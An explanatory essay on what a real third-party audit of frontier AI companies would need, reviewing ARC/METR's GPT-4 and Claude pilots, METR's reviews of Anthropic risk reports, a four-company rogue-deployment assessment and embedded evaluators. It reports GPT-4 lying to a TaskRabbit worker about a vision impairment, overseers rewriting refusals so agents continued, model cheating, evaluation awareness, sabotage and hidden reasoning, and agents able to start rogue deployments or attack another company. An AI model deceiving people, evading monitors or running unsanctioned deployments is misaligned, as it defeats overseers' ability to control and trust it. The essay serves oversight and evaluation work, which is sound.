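# What a meaningful third-party audit of an AI company would require

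## What separates an audit from a pilot or a research collaboration

The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are usually called frontier developers. They test their own models for dangerous abilities before release, but they also earn money by releasing them, so anyone reading their results has reason to want a second opinion. Outside organisations now test models before release too, and a few read the developers' internal documents. In a financial audit, an independent examiner sees a company's private records, checks them against a standard and signs a conclusion that investors who never saw the records can rely on. Much of the outside work on AI has lacked at least one of these elements, though people sometimes take it for auditing.

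The models in question are mostly large language models. A developer trains one on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on narrower material so that its answers suit its users. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. A typical one gives the model a set of hacking problems and counts how many it solves. An outside evaluator does this work without belonging to the developer.

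When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card (or "model card") describing the model's properties and risks. Anthropic's *Model reporting and information sharing* describes these cards as a way to share a model's intended purpose, limitations, training data and performance. The developer writes the card, including anything it contains about outsiders' tests. Outsiders who want to see an unreleased model may first have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids them to pass on what they learn.

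### The GPT-4 and Claude pilots

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside specialists to probe it that same month. The *GPT-4 System Card* says there were more than 50 of them and calls their work "red teaming", a structured search for flaws in which the testers think like attackers. One participant was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. METR says its mission is to discover and publish evidence about what advanced AI systems can do, the risks that follow and how well safeguards work.

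ARC examined one danger, that the model could keep itself running without human help by earning money, renting computers and setting up copies of itself. A language model on its own only produces text, so ARC placed GPT-4 inside a simple program that repeatedly ran the code the model wrote and fed back the results. The model could reason in writing before it acted and delegate parts of a job to copies of itself. In one test it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. OpenAI reported that ARC still found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own.

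*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), published at the end of that year, gives the fuller technical account. It describes four agents, meaning language models combined with tools that let them act. Three ran on versions of GPT-4, including a pre-release version, and the fourth ran on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Each attempted 12 tasks, which ranged from finding a password in a file system to using email to steal the university login of a real student who had consented. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. On the email task, one agent made a plausible plan but then researched a different person with the target's name. Anthropic has also confirmed the relationship in *Red teaming and model evaluations*, which lists ARC among the outside bodies that have evaluated its systems and mentions the same abilities to gather resources,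 make copies and resist being shut down.

This should have given only limited reassurance. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC had early access to several versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them and never had the final version that OpenAI released.

The lack of fine-tuning matters because developers use fine-tuning to teach models to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses may still be able to do what was asked, and further training by a thief, a customer or the developer itself could bring that ability out. Without fine-tuning, Kinniment and colleagues had to edit refusals by hand. When an agent wrote "I cannot complete this task", a human overseer changed the sentence to "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the agent continue. In the email task, the overseers did this ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions. They hoped to learn a little about what malicious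 actors might get from a model by fine-tuning it. The method could show only a little because changing a sentence doesn't teach the model anything new.

The missing final version matters because it was better than the earlier ones. OpenAI wrote that the released model had improvements in areas that had limited the earlier versions, such as problem-solving and context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. On long jobs, the agents in the 2023 experiments could no longer see their earliest actions once their history of actions and results exceeded that limit. A longer context removes part of this handicap, so a failure by an earlier version is weak evidence about the later one.

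In the document it published at the model's launch, OpenAI itself wrote that ARC would need to run experiments on the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky abilities. OpenAI therefore released the model before that judgement could be made. The team later met the first requirement by running two of the four agents that Kinniment and colleagues describe on GPT-4 as OpenAI offered it on 14 March 2023. Those agents also failed the harder tasks. The fine-tuning requirement remained unmet. The same researchers expected that fine-tuning could produce substantially more competent agents, even if the training wasn't aimed at replication, and they stated that their results put no upper bound on the risk from a model.

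### Why METR says that it audited nothing

METR later said publicly that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its work had consisted of research collaborations or informal pilots of what an audit might involve, and had not provided meaningful oversight. (A pilot tries out a method or working arrangement without giving the evaluator a lasting right to see, publish or influence anything.) METR was correcting a belief that it officially oversaw the large developers and would tell the public if it found something seriously worrying. It gave three reasons why this was wrong. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with neither a right nor a responsibility to reveal its findings outside the companies. There was no formal expectation that the findings would inform deployment decisions. And it had lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs.

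Too little access mainly makes reassuring results unreliable, and those are the results a developer most wants to cite. If a model replicates itself even though its tester works under heavy restrictions, the ability is proven. If the model fails, nobody can tell whether the cause is the model or the restrictions.

METR's wording distinguishes a right to disclose from a responsibility to disclose. The responsibility matters because an evaluator that hopes to work on the next model has a reason to stay quiet even when its contract lets it speak. With neither in place, the public learns nothing from the evaluator's silence, because it would have stayed silent whether the result was clean or alarming.

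Suppose an outside evaluator tests a model ten days before launch and finds that a short, easily guessed phrase makes it write working attacks on hospital networks nine times out of ten. The evaluator reports this to its contact at the company, who replies that the launch team knows about the problem and considers the risk acceptable because the company monitors accounts and will catch abusers. The company may catch them, but the evaluator has not seen the monitoring system and cannot check. Its contract forbids it to tell customers, a regulator or the press, and nothing obliges the company to delay the launch. The model launches on schedule with a system card that accurately states that outside experts tested it for misuse in hacking, which will probably make a hospital that reads it feel safer.

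Each of the three missing features would have changed a different part of that story, so none can substitute for another. With more access, the evaluator could have examined the monitoring and checked whether the company's answer was sound. With a right to publish, the evaluator could have informed the hospital, though possibly only after the launch. A formal role for the evaluator in the release decision would have delayed the launch until someone had dealt with the flaw, but the public might never have learned why.

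There is no evidence that anything like this happened with GPT-4 or Claude. OpenAI published ARC's main finding and listed the test's limits in terms unflattering to the company. But readers learned this only because OpenAI chose to disclose it, and an arrangement that depends on the developer behaving well adds little assurance beyond the developer's own word.

There is still a fair case for informal work. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and can also keep information that could enable misuse out of circulation. Concern about misuse may explain some of the reticence around the early pilots. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* records that when the evaluation team first described its work on GPT-4 and Claude, it left out transcripts and the details of its agents. The essay, written at the team's request, sets out one side of a live disagreement about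 whether publishing such information does more harm than good. An outsider cannot tell how much of such an omission comes from the contract and how much from the evaluator's own caution. Informal testing can also make a product safer, because a developer that hears about a flaw in private may well fix it. A fix benefits everyone, including people who never learn that the flaw existed, but they have no grounds for knowing that it was made.

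### From testing a model to auditing a company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed account of what would count as an audit. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party evaluation of developers' systems and practices against relevant standards, together with rigorous third-party verification of the developers' safety and security claims, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, for instance that a training run used a certain amount of computing power. "Assessment" covers evaluation, verification or both, and an audit is one demanding type of assessment, meant to give assurance to people who were not involved in it. Several of the authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, so they have an interest in demand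 for the service, although their definition adds little to what financial auditing already requires.

The 2023 pilots fall short of an audit in ways that go beyond METR's own list. ARC's criteria for "complete" and "partially complete" tasks graded an agent's progress, but they did not set how much progress would make a model unsafe to release, as a standard would. ARC was also measuring an ability that OpenAI wanted to know about, rather than checking a claim OpenAI had made about itself.

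An arrangement can be confidential and still count as an audit. The definition all but requires confidentiality, since no company would open its private records without some promise of discretion. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive material with financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms. In those settings, the evidence stays private and a conclusion is shared.

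The larger difference lies in what the examiner examines. An evaluation of a model asks what that model does under test. An audit of a company asks whether the company as a whole is managing its risks, and a good answer to one can sit alongside a bad answer to the other. Brundage and colleagues call the confusion of the two an abstraction error, and they describe four ways to fall into it:

- A developer runs many models at once, including unfinished versions, special builds for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The tested one may be the best behaved.
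- The same model behaves differently once someone changes the surrounding system, for example by loosening a filter or adding a tool, so a sound test result can go out of date without any change to the model.
- Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm inside a program that chains many small actions. The reverse happens too, when strong controls keep a worrying model at low risk.
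- A company may guard its public product well and its weights badly. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards that the evaluator tested.

ARC's work on GPT-4 had a version of the first problem, because ARC tested a different model from the one OpenAI released. More testing of the same early versions would not have fixed this. Other risks don't involve a public product. A developer can start using its own model inside the company, which is called internal deployment, long before a release, and a test that the developer schedules around its launch date will miss that use.

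An auditor of a company needs kinds of evidence that a model tester does not. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at computing hardware and how the company allocates it. They also want auditors to look at governance, which covers who decides on a release, what incentives the people who wrote internal documents had, and whether the procedures staff describe match the policy. An auditor might check a risk report, the developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose, against the records behind it. If the auditor cannot see those records, it may have to accept an attestation, a formal statement by the developer that something is true. An audit that relies mostly on attestations is close to the self-assessment it was supposed to replace.

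Model evaluations are no less important than audits, because a company with flawless procedures can still release a dangerous model, and only a test of the model will reveal the danger. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that auditing could turn into box-ticking. A sensible audit would include evaluations and treat their results as one part of the evidence.

The boundary is also less clear in practice than the definition suggests. Brundage and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist. They said most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users and paid far more attention to what models could do than to how companies were run. Yet in the same paper they count a METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four "AI Assurance Levels", while conceding that some other fields would not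 call work at that level an audit. Informal pilots have since given way to more substantial work. By the summer of 2026, METR had published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and a summary of its own pre-release evaluation of an OpenAI model, and a member of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems to find their weaknesses. Whether such work is an audit depends on its terms, which can be identified by asking four questions.

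### Four questions for any arrangement

**What may the outsider see?** The most limited form of access is black-box access, which lets the evaluator only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access is the deepest, and lets the evaluator inspect or alter the model itself, including its weights. Some evaluators get partial access between the two, such as to the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) or to a series of checkpoints (the versions a developer saves during training). For an audit of a company, access to documents and people matters as much. The fullest form so far is employee-level access, comparable to what the developer's own risk researchers have. One way to provide it is to embed an evaluator's staff in the company for weeks or months, as planned under new arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI. It also matters whether the developer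 can narrow the access partway through.

**Who decides what is published?** A developer may have the right to veto the report, or only to redact confidential passages before it comes out. If the developer can redact, it matters a great deal whether the evaluator may tell readers that something important is missing. When only the developer reports the result, readers may learn very little. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms, or don't name them.

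In METR's early pilots, findings had no formal effect on a release. A developer could promise to answer each finding in writing before release. A stronger arrangement includes a hold point, a stage at which work must stop until a named check has been passed. Someone has to decide in advance what counts as passing and who may overrule the result.

**Who selects and pays the outsider?** OpenAI chose its GPT-4 red teamers for their previous research or experience in the risk areas, and acknowledged that its selection had introduced biases and probably favoured the risks that already preoccupied academics and AI firms. METR received non-public access and free computing credits from the companies whose models it studied. Neither fact shows that anyone skewed a result, but a developer that chooses an evaluator separately for each model can, without giving a reason, drop one whose last report it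 disliked.

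## METR's published reviews of company risk assessments, 2025–2026

In its newer work with METR, Anthropic writes a risk report arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR publishes a judgment on whether the argument is sound. METR had published five of these reviews by early November 2026. They are closer to an audit than the GPT-4 tests were, because they check the developer's claims about itself.

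The first three reviews followed much the same steps. For the first two, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a full draft of its report, including the passages it planned to remove from the public version. For the third, it gave the team a non-public supplement with some of the evidence behind the report. The team asked Anthropic's staff questions, mostly in a shared chat channel, and read some of the internal material behind the report's claims. It then sent Anthropic a draft review and updated the draft to match the changes Anthropic made to its report or, in the third case, the changes METR expected. Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before METR published it.

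METR rates each main claim in a report separately on its evidence, its reasoning and whether METR agrees with it. METR can therefore agree with a conclusion but find the argument for it inadequate, as it did in May 2026. It calls an issue "significant" if it adds real uncertainty to a claim, and "critical" only if it is likely to affect the report's key conclusion. The first three reviews identify no critical issues.

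### The summer 2025 pilot

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assessed the risk of sabotage by two models, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic defined sabotage as a model acting on its own, against its developer's wishes, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do safety research badly or corrupt the training data of its successors. Anthropic described the exercise as practice for possible obligations under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks from its models. It judged the risk to be very low but not fully negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

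Anthropic shared the draft with METR on 20 August 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also supplied a draft critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier tests of its models' behavior, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 fell below one of its danger thresholds. METR could also talk to Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, about its tests of an early version of Opus 4.

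METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, which METR calls an assurance checklist. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that METR had seen everything researchers would consider essential for judging how capable the model might be. Because Anthropic's answers were attestations, METR tried to test them by asking to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them privately. METR interviewed only one person before publication, which is a weak check on a long list of statements, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

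METR achieved more with written follow-up questions. Developers read a model's chain of thought partly to catch bad intentions. This works less well if training has penalised the model for writing such intentions down, because the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic may well have given its first answer in good faith, so auditors have reason to look beyond a company's attestation even when the company is honest.

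METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might do some simple misaligned reasoning (reasoning directed at goals the developer did not intend) "instinctually", without writing it out, and Anthropic's tests might then miss it. METR thought this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. The number fell partly because of changes to the report and partly because of answers that Anthropic gave METR privately. METR could not verify every answer. In particular, it had no direct way to check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

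### Four criteria for redactions

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on what it had cut from the report. METR judged the redactions by four criteria and used them again in March 2026:

- Scope: what kind of information the company removed, and how much of it.
- Justification: whether METR agrees with the reasons the company gives in public.
- Balance: whether the cuts weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency.
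- Materiality: whether anything removed matters to METR's disagreements with the report.

Ordinary readers probably benefit most from being told whether redactions are material, since they can guess that a company has trade secrets but can't tell whether its argument depends on them. In the 2025 pilot, METR found the redactions small and reasonable. Two did matter to its assessment, because they concerned how much Opus 4 differed from an earlier model and how much Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a note to the public report describing what it had shared on those points.

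The Opus 4.6 report contained five redactions, four of them labelled as protecting intellectual property. METR pointed out that one of those four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. It also thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in another redacted passage with little downside. None of this had much influence on METR's conclusions.

The criteria apply only to passages that a company has visibly redacted. Anthropic also privately told METR things that never appeared in the report, and METR did not review whether the report should have included them. In the May 2026 review, METR had no redactions to judge, although the section relied substantially on internal evidence that the public couldn't see.

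### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 and shared its sabotage report on the model with METR on 11 February. METR asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, sent back a draft review on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic was right to call the risk "very low but not negligible", but that several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

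METR was least persuaded by the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide bad goals from Anthropic's behavioural tests. It marked its view of that claim "uncertain", a mark it used nowhere else in the review. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios, which METR expected models could recognise as tests. A model with this "evaluation awareness" may behave better than it otherwise would. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way.

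METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had offered very little evidence of what the model could not do. The company relied mostly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR didn't think would reliably catch a worrying new ability.

METR based some of its ratings on private correspondence. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training exercises that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the exercises and that people had done a basic check of those. METR then downgraded an issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also admitted to methodological problems in SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and said that Opus 4.6 would probably score lower than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more inclined to expect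 undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. The second reaction seems right to me, because an error found by accident usually means there are others.

Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant and six minor issues. METR had objected, for instance, that Anthropic attributed the risk of misalignment mainly to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, when other stages of training could also cause it. Even so, METR recommends that readers use its review of the 11 February version. The revised report includes fixes that METR prompted, so the original is better evidence of how well Anthropic assesses risk without help.

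### The survey of 16 employees

METR's next review, which covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, focused on the same survey. Anthropic argued that neither Opus 4.6 nor the company's less capable models were likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. It used AI research as an early indicator for the other fields, and reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Its models had reached the top of the scale on most of its autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on its staff's opinions.

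Anthropic showed METR the survey questions, an internal review of the report, summaries of its follow-up conversations with respondents and some results of its monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several faults in the survey. The lowest likelihood staff could choose on the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at one in a thousand. Anthropic also told staff at the start of the survey that it would use the survey to rule a danger level in or out, and in the key table it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

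Five of the 16 participants first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR thought that following up only on the worrying answers could bias the result, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. METR also learned that one of the five had never directly given the reassuring answer.

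METR (2026) wrote in its summary of the original review that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field supported it. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that progress might speed up enormously even without full automation, if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction.

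METR expected Anthropic to clarify that one respondent had not answered the question directly and that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's supporting software. METR removed one significant and one minor issue in anticipation of these corrections. The larger faults remained because only a better survey or other evidence could have fixed them.

### The reviews of October and November 2026

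Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, mainly covered Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a model the company used internally. METR reviewed two of the report's sections on very different terms.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". The newsletter thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized the verdict as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. Anthropic redacted nothing. After Anthropic's feedback, METR made mostly minor wording changes to its review and kept all its conclusions. METR's agreement here deserves less weight than its agreement in 2025, when it had asked its own questions and seen some of the underlying data.

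The section on automated R&D received far more scrutiny. Over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, Anthropic gave METR internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview employees. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, as Anthropic claimed, but that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also found that the public report understated how much Anthropic's work was accelerating, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

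In a broader assessment published the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier rate. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that AI itself accounted for much of the increase, the kind of partial automation it had accused Anthropic in May of overlooking. METR cautioned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks.

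Readers can check little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. That reason is serious but also convenient for a company, and outsiders can't judge how many of the redactions it justifies.

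McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including how the company measured against its policy. That promise was the main response to the threshold finding on the day METR published.

### How long after release the reviews appeared

METR published every review after Anthropic had released the main public model it covered.

| METR's review | Main models | Public release | Time from release to review |
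|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | May and August 2025 | About five months and twelve weeks |
| 12 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Early February 2026 | About five weeks |
| 8 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Early February 2026 | About three months |
| 20 October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | June 2026 for Mythos 5 | About four months |
| 5 November 2026 | Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026 | June 2026 for Mythos 5 | Nearly five months |

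The delay affected what METR could conclude. By March, customers had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability, and METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident without that record. In May, METR said that with only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated R&D was very low. It would also have requested much more information and might have rated some issues critical.

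METR reasonably counted the record of public use as evidence, because large numbers of users try things that no test designer thinks of. But that record doesn't exist on the day of release, so a review of Opus 4.6 that had to finish before launch would have reached a less confident conclusion about sabotage and possibly a different one about R&D. There is also no public record for a model used only inside the company. And public use is weaker evidence about sabotage than about ordinary faults, since a model capable of sabotage might hide it.

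### The Frontier Risk Report

In February 2026 METR also began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and this time it wrote the risk assessment itself. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered each company as a whole from 16 February to 16 March, regardless of upcoming releases.

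According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR ran its own tests and also used public sources and the findings of a staff member who had worked inside Anthropic. It then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

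METR organised the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed against the companies' safeguards). It concluded that agents plausibly had all three needed to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. It expected their robustness to grow substantially in the following months.

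The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a notice, and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information the companies offered. But the companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some details that supported METR's main claims were therefore left out without any note.

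A company could also leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### The four questions applied to both forms

METR's access to information changed with each review of Anthropic. Within about two weeks in the autumn of 2026, METR published one review based on a single document and another based on 11 weeks of internal data. In the four-company pilot, it could test the strongest internal models itself, but it depended on each company for information about monitoring and internal use. Neither the Anthropic reviews nor the pilot gave METR a right to the same access in future reviews.

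Anthropic could veto publication of METR's March, May and October 2026 reviews. METR accepted this while it was trying out the process, but said in March that it wanted future company checks to cover only redactions. The one safeguard in the March and May reviews was that METR could say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if it was never published. For the November publications, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. In the four-company pilot, METR controlled the wording, but each company decided whether its own non-public facts could be released.

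No METR finding could formally delay a model's release, though Anthropic changed its reports in response to METR. METR did not tie the four-company pilot to releases. The practice of external review was also only partly settled. In thezvi's reading, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3 of Anthropic's scaling policy commits the company only to "work towards a practice of" seeking public external review of its risk reports. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee its public mission, can also request a review, but it had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

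**Who selected and paid METR?** Anthropic brought METR in to review its reports, and the four companies joined METR's pilot voluntarily. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, according to ETV Bharat, although companies give it free usage that it also uses for its own research and engineering. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, so METR probably does not need any one company's money, but it does need the companies' cooperation. METR wrote that needing good working relationships had influenced the silent exit option and had made it slower to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

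## METR's team inside Anthropic

Most of METR's reviews started from a report that Anthropic had written, so Anthropic largely decided what METR examined. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outsiders work inside the company and investigate for themselves.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay dated 12 September 2026. He argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that AI had begun to help build its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to.

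He proposed three steps. In the first, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the developer kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. It would also help judge the models' alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) during and after training. The other two steps depend on rival companies and on governments, but Anthropic could take the first alone, and it committed to doing so at once.

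### What the six evaluators may see

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access. Infobae reports that the team has six members, with company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees are allowed to tell the team most of what they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, and Clubic reports that the company encourages them to do so.

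Working inside the company should help evaluators most with problems that nobody has written down. An outsider who reviews a risk report can question its claims but has to guess at what it leaves out. An embedded evaluator might hear that a team skipped a safety check to meet a launch date, and could then look for the records. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators could observe models during training and follow the decisions about how to build and deploy them.

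METR still cannot see customer data. This is the easiest exclusion to defend, since Anthropic's customers never agreed to let METR read their conversations. But it means METR depends heavily on Anthropic to learn what the models do when customers use them.

The team also can't see legally privileged information, such as confidential exchanges between Anthropic and its lawyers. Almost any company would insist on this restriction, but it could matter after a serious incident. A company's lawyers may direct the internal investigation, and the most candid account of what went wrong may then be privileged. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has used privilege to keep safety information from METR.

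The third exclusion, model architecture, is the most directly relevant to risk. A model's architecture, or internal design, affects how much it can reason without writing anything down. If Anthropic adopted a design that allowed far more of this unwritten reasoning, its models' chains of thought would reveal less, and an evaluator who relied on them would need to know. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, so METR's access depends on Anthropic's decision.

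The fear of leaks has some basis. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either case.

Anthropic's agreement also separates the six from the rest of METR. They work under enforceable agreements, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This makes a leak less likely, but it also leaves fewer people who can catch the team's mistakes, because a METR colleague who doubts one of its conclusions can't check the evidence.

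### What the team may publish

Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes about the company's risks, incidents or practices. This is a real change from METR's earlier reviews, but it apparently applies only to the embedded team, since Anthropic still had a veto over the review METR published on 20 October, five days after the announcement.

Anthropic can still require redactions, but only within narrow categories defined in advance, so it can't invent a new reason to redact after reading an embarrassing draft. The report is published even if parts are removed, whereas a veto could keep the public from ever learning that it exists.

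How much protection this gives depends on the categories, which the press accounts of the terms do not list. In its own post, Anthropic gives computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. If the categories cover all such information, Anthropic could still remove much of the evidence about how fast its models are improving, as it did in METR's separate assessment of 5 November.

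METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. For example, it could write that Anthropic had cut three paragraphs about a training run, that no competitor could have used them, and that one of METR's conclusions depended on them. That would give readers reason to be suspicious, but they still wouldn't see the paragraphs. The published accounts mention no neutral party who could overrule Anthropic.

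These terms are better than the ones Anthropic first wanted. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

### Three tiers of evaluator

The METR team has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

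| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluators named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations, with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluator may criticise publicly | None |
| Third | Employee-level access | Similar to the second tier | METR |

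SecureBio is a non-profit that works on biological threats. It has published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights once that review is finished.

Clubic reports that newer partners start on narrower terms while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. This is sensible when a careless evaluator might leak something that would help someone build a weapon. But it also gives these partners a reason to please Anthropic, which decides whether their reviews are published and whether they get broader terms.

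Anthropic lists four things that evaluators need: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. The first tier lacks freedom to publish. SecureBio's work may be excellent, but the public will see only the reviews that Anthropic approves.

### Accenture and Faculty

Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator before it named METR. It announced the partnership on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture bought in 2026, leads the work. Its staff will attack Anthropic's models to find flaws, assess the models' alignment and test their safeguards. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Accenture will do similar work for other developers, and Anthropic expects that developers will eventually use several evaluators at once.

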